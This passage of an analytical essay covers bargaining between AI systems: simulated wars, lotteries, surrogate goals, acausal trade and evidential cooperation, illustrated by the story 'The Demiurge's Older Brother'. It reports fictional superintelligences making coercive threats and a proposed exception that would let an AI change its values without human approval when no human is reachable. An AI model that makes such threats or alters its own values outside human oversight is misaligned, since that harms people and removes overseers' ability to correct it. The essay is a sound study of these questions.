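A side can meet the condition of participation independence and still demand more because of the lottery. For example, it might demand 60% from every opponent because it expects most of them to take part, even though it would demand only 50% from an opponent it knew would stay out. An opponent that stays out then faces a higher demand and a real war. The Center hasn't settled which condition a cautious opponent would insist on.

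Renegotiation programs satisfy participation independence automatically when the players submit them at the same time, because the default program makes the same demand whether or not the other side renegotiates. Sides that can't read each other's code could instead keep their demands steady by using an outside bettor. S and W would promise that, if negotiation failed, they would hold the lottery and then S would pay the bettor 15 units and W would pay 5. Their expected payoffs after a failed negotiation would be 75 and 5, the same as in a war, so the bargaining range would still run from 5 to 25. If the bettor thought the talks had a 23% chance of failing, it would pay up to 4.6 units in advance for this promise, and S and W could share that payment.

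### Trusting the prediction

A simulated war is acceptable only if each side thinks the simulation is at least as fair to its own side as a real war would be. Both sides have a reason to exaggerate the forces they report to the simulator. Each may also suspect that the other has tampered with the simulator.

A side with a secret advantage faces a worse problem. Suppose S thinks it equally likely that W has or hasn't found a weakness in S's defences that would raise W's chance of victory to 50%. If S agrees to a simulation immediately, it expects 50 units in one case and 90 in the other, an average of 70. If finding and fixing the weakness would take 3 units, S does better to repair its defences first and then accept a simulation, which would leave it with 90 minus 3, or 87. If W has found the weakness, it can foresee this delay. It attacks because it expects 45 units from attacking immediately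 and only 10 from a simulation after the repairs.

The sides could avoid this by binding themselves to the simulation's outcome before either has a secret worth protecting. W can then reveal the weakness to the simulator without losing its benefit.

To verify that S hasn't raised its demands, W must also know what S would have demanded in a situation that never arose. Nobody can check a prediction about that by waiting to see what happens. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that programs can establish such facts by reading each other. The Center wants to find out whether a surrogate goal could work instead. If S gives its negotiator the surrogate goal and leaves all the bargaining to that negotiator, W might need to verify only the change in goals.

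### Accepting a lost lottery

Whoever loses the lottery would rather fight than accept the result. If W wins, S owes W all 100 units, but S still has the stronger army and expects 75 from a war. If S wins, W is left with nothing and expects 5 from a war.

A fixed division doesn't have this weakness. If W keeps 10 units and S takes 90, each has more than it expects from fighting, so neither has a reason to attack while both stay armed. Since the division gives each the same expected share as the lottery, agents that value every unit equally should prefer the more stable division. They could also hold 100 separate lotteries for one unit each. W would then get fewer than 5 units only about 2% of the time, and more than 25 almost never, so the loser would rarely want to fight.

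The sides need the all-or-nothing lottery when they can't divide the prize, or when they disagree about the odds and will accept only a simulated war. Something must then hold the loser to the result. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest courts or the loss of a good reputation, but S would have to lose more than 75 units by breaking its word, five times the loss needed to stop S from cheating a disarmed W out of its 15 units. Programs that control the armies could carry out the result directly, provided nobody could switch them off.

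The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions two historical precedents for its proposal: single combat between champions, and "counting coup", in which a Plains warrior won honour by touching an enemy without killing him. It acknowledges that both differ from the proposal in important ways.

### Committing too late

An agent can rule out all of these methods by committing to something else first. If W has irrevocably committed to fight a real war unless it keeps 24 units, it can't switch to a lottery when S refuses. W could have avoided this by making an exception for any opponent willing to accept a simulated war, but an agent in a commitment race may commit before it thinks of that exception.

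The order of commitments matters most for surrogate goals. If S's negotiator already minds the burning of W's gold when it decides how much to demand, it will be careful, because a failed negotiation would be bad by its own standards. But if S's government sets the demands first and gives the negotiator its surrogate goal afterwards, the government can demand as much as it likes, since it knows that the threats will target something it doesn't care about. W would then have good reason to refuse to cooperate.

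Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. The Center gives the example of a safety rule that an AI system must never change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could give approval, the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal to limit further damage. The Center proposes a narrow exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any human. It expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements in most cases without help, but doesn't think this is certain enough to rely on. It also warns that teaching systems to avoid hasty commitments might make them delay useful ones.

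Much of the theory behind this advice is unsettled. The guarantee for renegotiation programs assumes that both players commit at the same time. The Center says unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, but the Center hasn't checked the details. If an opponent that has already moved is harder to persuade, agents would need to adopt these methods early.

The assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation may also be false. An opponent that refuses to renegotiate might treat all renegotiators more harshly, without examining what each one's default program would have done. The Center has also found a flaw in the guarantee's program. It offers the minimum to anyone who uses a program of the same kind, so an opponent can bargain harder during renegotiation at little risk. Making the offer conditional on the opponent's restraint would probably fix this, but the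 Center has not yet formally confirmed it.

Oesterheld has raised a more basic question about why agents should compare a safe Pareto improvement only with their default. Aliceland's new instructions are better than telling its commission to play the original game as well as it can, but they may not be better than ordering the commission to send an army whatever happens, if Aliceland thinks Bobbesia would learn of the order and back down. Renegotiation programs partly resolve this, because a player can attach a replacement rule to any default, including an order to send the army. The player then has to believe that its opponent won't treat it differently for adding the rule.

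## Offering terms to an opponent one has never met

Lotteries and renegotiation programs are for sides that can exchange terms or read each other's code. In *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, 9-tsiak can do neither because it has had no contact with the older machine it fears. It bargains instead with a simulation based on general reasoning about what such a machine would be like.

The simulated machine replies that it is frightened too. It may be the oldest in the universe, but it couldn't know that when it woke, and only one machine can be first. So it spent its first milliseconds working out how to surrender to something older. It describes two civilisations a thousand light years apart, at about the same stage of development. A machine that wakes in one can't tell whether it is first, because the other may have built a machine centuries ago that hasn't arrived yet. The simulated machine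 proposes that whichever is stronger should protect the weaker one's values, as long as this isn't too inconvenient. 9-tsiak agrees to do this for every machine that has made the same commitment.

The argument for the pact runs as follows:

1. A new machine doesn't know whether it is stronger or weaker than the others it may meet.
2. Without a pact, the stronger machine would take everything.
3. Each machine would rather be sure of keeping something than gamble on being the stronger.
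4. Each can work out how the other reasons without any contact.
5. Their policies are linked, so if one machine adopts a policy of sparing the weaker, the other is more likely to have adopted it too.
6. Each will keep to the policy even after it learns that it is the stronger.
7. Each therefore does better by adopting the policy.

9-tsiak first threatened to do harm if it lost, but it ends by promising to be merciful if it wins. This makes the pact more like insurance than a conditional surrender, because everyone agrees to it before knowing who will be lucky, and the lucky then help the unlucky.

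### Trading without contact

In an acausal trade, two agents can't communicate or affect each other, but each does something the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. An agent first has to estimate what other agents exist and what they want, then work out which of them would return a favour if they expected one from it.

*Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a 2026 online post, describes a history student who finds evidence of an ancient civilisation that wanted apples in particular places and would donate to charity in return. The student thinks its descendants probably still exist, and puts an apple in the right spot. A reader objected that these descendants could look for the apple, so it would cause the donation in the ordinary way. If they could never look, they would have to donate because they predicted the apple, and the student would then seem to get the donation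 with or without placing it. The trade makes sense only if their prediction somehow depends on what the student does.

This can happen if the other side predicts the student very accurately, for example by simulation, or if the two sides reason so similarly that each one's choice is evidence about the other's. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a reply to common objections, uses "acausal trade" only for deals based on prediction and calls those based on similarity "evidential cooperation". The standard example is two nearly identical programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma in separate rooms. If one cooperates, that is evidence that the other probably will too. Causal decision theory, which judges an act only by its effects, still recommends defecting, because neither program's choice affects the other's. Evidential decision theory, which also considers what an act is evidence for,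 recommends cooperating if the programs are similar enough.

9-tsiak's pact is only partly acausal, since the machines may one day meet. The stronger machine could then inspect the weaker one and check what it had committed to. But the weaker machine couldn't make the stronger one keep its side of the pact, so it would still be relying on a promise that nobody had communicated.

### Merged values and separate territories

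The simulated machine suggests two kinds of settlement. In the first, a "values handshake", both machines replace their goals with an average of the two sets of goals. In the other, the stronger machine leaves the weaker one alone in its own star system.

Merging can produce more of what both machines want. Suppose one wants paperclips and the other wants thumbtacks. Fifty star systems can each make two tonnes of paperclips or one of thumbtacks, and another fifty can each make one tonne of paperclips or two of thumbtacks. If the machines split each group evenly, they get 75 tonnes each of what they want. If they merge, they can use every system for what it makes best, which gives 100 tonnes of each product. They could get the same result by exchanging star systems, but merging also removes the need to defend a border. Once both have the same goal, neither has any reason to attack the other,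 so the weaker machine no longer has to rely on the victor's promise. But the stronger machine still has to go through with the merger, and nobody can force it to.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) shows that cooperating agents reach an efficient outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities. A goal's weight need not equal its share of the resources, which also depends on the shape of the utility functions. Suppose paperclips get a weight of 0.6 and thumbtacks 0.4, and every star system can make either equally well. If utility is linear, the merged machine makes only paperclips, because each one counts for more than a thumbtack. If utility is the square root of the amount made, it devotes about 69% of its resources to paperclips.

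A reader, KT, asked how far a machine should let others dilute its original goal, and whether two machines with exactly opposite goals could agree. They couldn't usefully merge, since an equal average of "maximise A" and "minimise A" is indifferent to A. Dividing territory wouldn't help either if each cared equally about A everywhere, because one's gain would be the other's loss. They could still gain by avoiding the losses of a war.

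### What a machine unsure of its rank would accept

Suppose two machines will meet and the stronger will take all 100 units of territory without any losses from fighting. Each machine's utility is the square root of the territory it gets, so all 100 units are worth 10 and 50 are worth 7.07. If each is equally likely to be the stronger, each has an expected utility of 5 without an agreement. Both do better by agreeing in advance to split the territory equally. If their utility were linear, the agreement would not raise their expected utility.

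A machine that is 90% sure it is the stronger one values the gamble at 9 and won't accept less than a guaranteed 81 units. If the other machine agrees about the odds, it values its own 10% chance at 1 and would accept one guaranteed unit.

| Chance of being the stronger | Value of the gamble | Least it would accept | Least the other would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 25 units | 25 units |
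| 71% | 7.1 | 50 units | 8.4 units |
| 90% | 9 | 81 units | 1 unit |
| 99% | 9.9 | 98 units | 0.01 units |

Naclador, a reader of *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, objected that a very early machine has little incentive to join the pact, because it can be fairly sure of never meeting a stronger one. Another reader, Eponymous, expected machines to agree on an exchange rate that gave older ones a larger share. The example supports Eponymous. The 90% machine refuses an equal split, but both machines gain from any division that gives that machine between 81 and 99 units. As it becomes more certain, this range narrows and moves closer to the whole amount. So 9-tsiak is wrong to think that the pact would guarantee it "complete equality" with all earlier machines.

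A smaller promise is much easier to accept. Suppose each machine promises only to leave the loser one unit. A machine that is 99% sure of winning then gets 9.95 when it wins and 1 when it loses, an average of about 9.86, which is slightly less than the 9.9 it expects from the gamble. A machine that is 90% sure averages about 9.05, which is more than the 9 it expects from the gamble. The promise benefits a machine whose confidence is below about 95%. Leaving a defeated rival one star system out of billions would be an even smaller sacrifice, so a more confident machine could agree to it.

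Another reader, Jules, suggested that a machine's power would soon grow only as fast as it could reach new stars, so its position in space might matter more than a head start. An early machine would then have less reason to be sure of its rank. But uncertainty helps only if the machines don't settle it by assuming they are stronger. If both are 90% sure of being the stronger, they demand at least 162 units between them, whereas if both are as pessimistic as 9-tsiak, they would accept almost any division.

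As Rahien.din worried, a machine that kept such pacts with millions of others would see its share shrink towards nothing, but the value of its chance of being the strongest would shrink even faster. If 100 equally placed machines split 100 units, each gets one unit, worth 1 to it. Having all 100 units would be worth 10, so a 1% chance of getting them is worth only 0.1.

The pact works only if the machine that turns out to be stronger keeps it, but in the two-machine example that machine gets 7.07 by sharing equally and 10 by taking everything. It might still share if a third, even stronger machine could arrive later, destroy any machine that broke the pact, and leave the others with what they have. Sharing equally is better if the chance of this is above about 29%. If the pact requires giving up only one unit, a chance of 0.5% is enough. A machine that knows it is the strongest has no such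 reason to share, and would keep the pact only if it chose updatelessly or had bound itself earlier.

### A demand from a machine that may never exist

The simulated machine then asks 9-tsiak to spare the civilisation that would build it, because it can't promote its values if nobody ever builds it. 9-tsiak refuses because "nonexistent beings hold no leverage". The simulated machine replies that if it does exist, it will destroy any machine that hasn't promised to spare its makers in the case where they never build it.

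9-tsiak objects that once the machine exists, it will no longer need this protection and so would have no incentive to carry out the threat. The simulated machine answers by comparing itself to Parfit's hitchhiker, who pays for a rescue that has already happened. It regards itself as an algorithm whose output helps determine whether anyone ever runs it, and it will act accordingly even after someone has. 9-tsiak gives in and promises to spare every planet that might produce a superintelligence, send no signals there and hide its large engineering works. The story ends on Earth in 2114, where a man asks a sixty-year-old superintelligence why no aliens ever came. It replies that it was responsible, although it didn't exist at the time.

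The threat comes from an older machine that might exist, and 9-tsiak doesn't know whether it does. Suppose that sparing young civilisations lowers 9-tsiak's payoff from 10 to 9.95 if there is no older machine. If there is one, 9-tsiak gets 7.07 if it has promised to spare them and 0 if it hasn't. Promising is then better if the chance of an older machine is above about 0.7%, counting only machines that can detect the missing promise and would punish it.

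It is hard to see why a machine would. Loquat, another reader, pointed out that any machine thinking about the question already exists, and nothing it does can undo that. It might do better to make peace with existing machines and conquer young civilisations before they could build competitors. Punishing machines that had done this would also be dangerous, since their conquests might have made them stronger. Another reader, deciusbrutus, added that no sensible machine would let a machine known to have made such a threat expand. The threat could therefore provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

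*Acausal trade* (Armstrong, 2017) gives a more general reason for doubt. An agent that expects to face problems like Parfit's hitchhiker benefits from changing how it makes decisions beforehand, but no agent can do this before it exists. Suppose you learn that there was an even chance that someone with radically different values would have been born in your place. You might both have gained from agreeing in advance that whoever was born would partly serve the other's values. Now that you exist, you have nothing to gain from honouring that agreement. Armstrong compares this to selling insurance too late. The hitchhiker, by contrast, already existed before the rescue and wanted to be the kind of person who would pay.

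Armstrong allows some exceptions. If someone simulated both possible agents before creating either, the simulations would benefit from a deal, and an agent that couldn't tell whether it was a simulation might benefit from agreeing. Agents would also benefit from joining if a large network of agents punished anyone who refused. The story needs such a network. Each machine has a reason to obey the rule if most machines enforce it, but no machine has a reason to start if none do.

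Seth, another reader, thought the demand would contradict itself if every possible machine could make it. The simulated machine insists that nobody influence its makers, because they might then start a new religion and build a machine with different values. But that other machine would exist only because of the interference, so it could demand interference on equally good grounds. 9-tsiak can't satisfy both demands. If they are equally likely to come from a machine that enforces them, they cancel out.

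### Whether a model can stand in for the real opponent

9-tsiak calls its simulation a "generic model of potential negotiation partner". Two programs that read each other's code are each examining their actual opponent, but 9-tsiak's model contains only what it could infer in its first few milliseconds. Rahien.din suspected that 9-tsiak might simply be agreeing with its own assumptions. If it had assumed that older machines have linear utility and no fear of anything older, the simulation would have rejected the pact.

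A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* raised a stronger version of this objection. Discussions of acausal trade usually describe two agents that model each other, but agents without contact know only what they can deduce from a general picture of the universe. There are far more possible agents than atoms in the visible universe, so not even a superintelligence could work out what each would do. For every civilisation that rewards putting apples in a certain place, there might be another that wants the apples gone.

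The post replies that all trades involve uncertainty, so an agent can offer less when it is less sure of being repaid. That works when the agent knows what its partners want and doubts only whether they will deliver, but it doesn't help an agent that can't tell what would benefit its partners from what would harm them. The pact to spare the weaker is less vulnerable to this problem than a trade in apples or paperclips, because nearly all machines, even those with very different goals, would prefer not to be destroyed. 9-tsiak can therefore offer the pact without knowing anything else about them. Merging values is much harder because 9-tsiak has to know what the others value.

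### Which pact to join

Machines that all want a pact may still choose different ones. One might commit to equal shares, another to shares that depend on age, and a third to leaving each loser its home star. 9-tsiak has promised to spare only machines that have made the same commitment. If two machines interpret "the same" differently, each may treat the other as an outsider and fight it, although both meant to be merciful. Another commenter on the post compared the problem to Pascal's wager, which offers an infinite reward as a reason to believe in God but no way to choose among rival gods.

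Treutlein models the choice as a bargaining problem and suggests Nash's solution as a natural point for agents to converge on, because it follows from plausible conditions that any of them could discover. But Nash's solution depends on the conflict payoffs, which are unclear when nobody negotiates. They could come from what each agent would do if it ignored the others or if it used threats. Some agents might also do better by forming a smaller pact.

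Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* gives an example with three players, A, B and C. A can press a button that takes $1 each from A and C and gives $3 to B. B has a button that takes $1 each from B and C and gives $3 to A. If both press, A and B gain $2 each and C loses $2. C can pay $1 to give A and B $1 each, which raises their gains to $3 each and C's loss to $3. A and B would then have to give C $3 between them just to bring it back to zero, leaving them with $1.50 each, so they prefer to leave C out and keep $2 each. Older machines might likewise agree to spare one another and divide up the younger ones.

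In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that advanced civilisations may already have settled on norms or agreements, and that humanity has moral and prudential reasons to build superintelligence that respects them. With a single established set of norms, a new machine would not have to choose among pacts. However, *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a reply from March 2026, argues that Bostrom's view rests on poorly supported assumptions about what such civilisations want and whether alien and artificial minds would reason alike. A new machine would also have to work out what the norms were before anyone told it.

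### Whether the choices of unlike machines are linked

The pact also depends on how strongly the machines' policies are linked. In the earlier example with even odds, a machine that promises equal shares gives up 2.93 if it turns out to be the stronger. If it turns out to be the weaker, it gains 7.07, but only if the other machine has made and kept the same promise. Promising is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance that the other machine does so by more than 2.93/7.07, or about 41 percentage points. The promise gains nothing if the other machine would have shared equally anyway or would never have done so.

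Finnveden derives a similar condition for two agents in different situations. One agent's influence on the other is how much more likely the second is to cooperate if the first does. An agent's leverage is how much good it can do the other for each unit it gives up. If at least one agent can adjust the size of its contribution, a deal that benefits both is possible when the product of both influences and both leverages is greater than 1.

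Suppose Alice wants paperclips but can make six staples with the resources needed for one paperclip. Bob wants staples and can make either equally easily. If each has an influence of 10 percentage points on the other, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, which is too low for a deal. Suppose instead that the universe contains huge numbers of agents like Alice and like Bob. When Alice decides to make staples, others like her become more likely to do so too, and the paperclips they give up matter far more to her than the ones she gives up herself. The relevant factor is then the ratio of her influence on agents like Bob to her influence on agents like herself. If these influences are 10 and 20 percentage points, and the same holds for Bob, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 = 1.5, and a deal is possible.

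Critics doubt that agents with different values influence each other much. Buhler (2023), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, argues that two agents' decisions are usually linked because the agents share an origin, such as similar genes, experiences or design, which also tends to give them shared values. Even one person may reason differently enough before and after lunch to break the link, so links between strangers with different values should be rare. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, also expects agents to be much more correlated with those who share their values. This doubt applies to humans and early AI systems, and probably to advanced superintelligences too.

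*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* answers the worry that the influence is small by arguing that a small influence on each of a vast number of agents adds up to a large one. This doesn't address the worry that the influence falls mostly on agents with the same values, because the numbers of agents cancel out in Finnveden's condition and only the relative influence remains. If Alice and Bob each had 1 point of influence on the other kind of agent and 20 on their own, their combined leverage would have to be above 400 instead of 4.

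In Treutlein's model, the gains from cooperation shrink quickly as agents expect fewer of their potential partners to have different values. Suppose there are two kinds of agent with square-root utility, and each can divide its resources between its own values and the other kind's. If each thinks that half of the agents it might cooperate with are of the other kind, the best pact has each spend half its resources on the other kind's values, and each expects to gain 41%. If each thinks only a quarter are, the best pact has them give away 10% and gain about 5%. At a tenth, they give away about 1% and gain 0.6%. With logarithmic utility, the gains fall more slowly.

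*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* also suggests that unlike agents could be linked through a more abstract choice. Even if their available actions have nothing in common, each can decide whether to commit to helping the others' values in general, and they may face that decision in much the same way. Updateless choice could make their positions more alike, since each agent would set aside some of what it has learned about its own situation. The paper acknowledges unpublished work arguing that the differences in the agents' options are serious enough to make the idea irrelevant, but disagrees with it.

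9-tsiak and the older machine have different makers and different goals, so a shared origin can't link their policies. They share only their starting position, in which each was unsure of its rank and had reason to fear something older. If this links their policies only weakly, a promise of equal shares isn't worth making. At even odds, a promise to leave the loser one unit needs a link of only about 5 percentage points, because the winner gives up 0.05 and the loser gains 1. A machine that is 90% sure of winning would need a link of about 45 points for the same promise.
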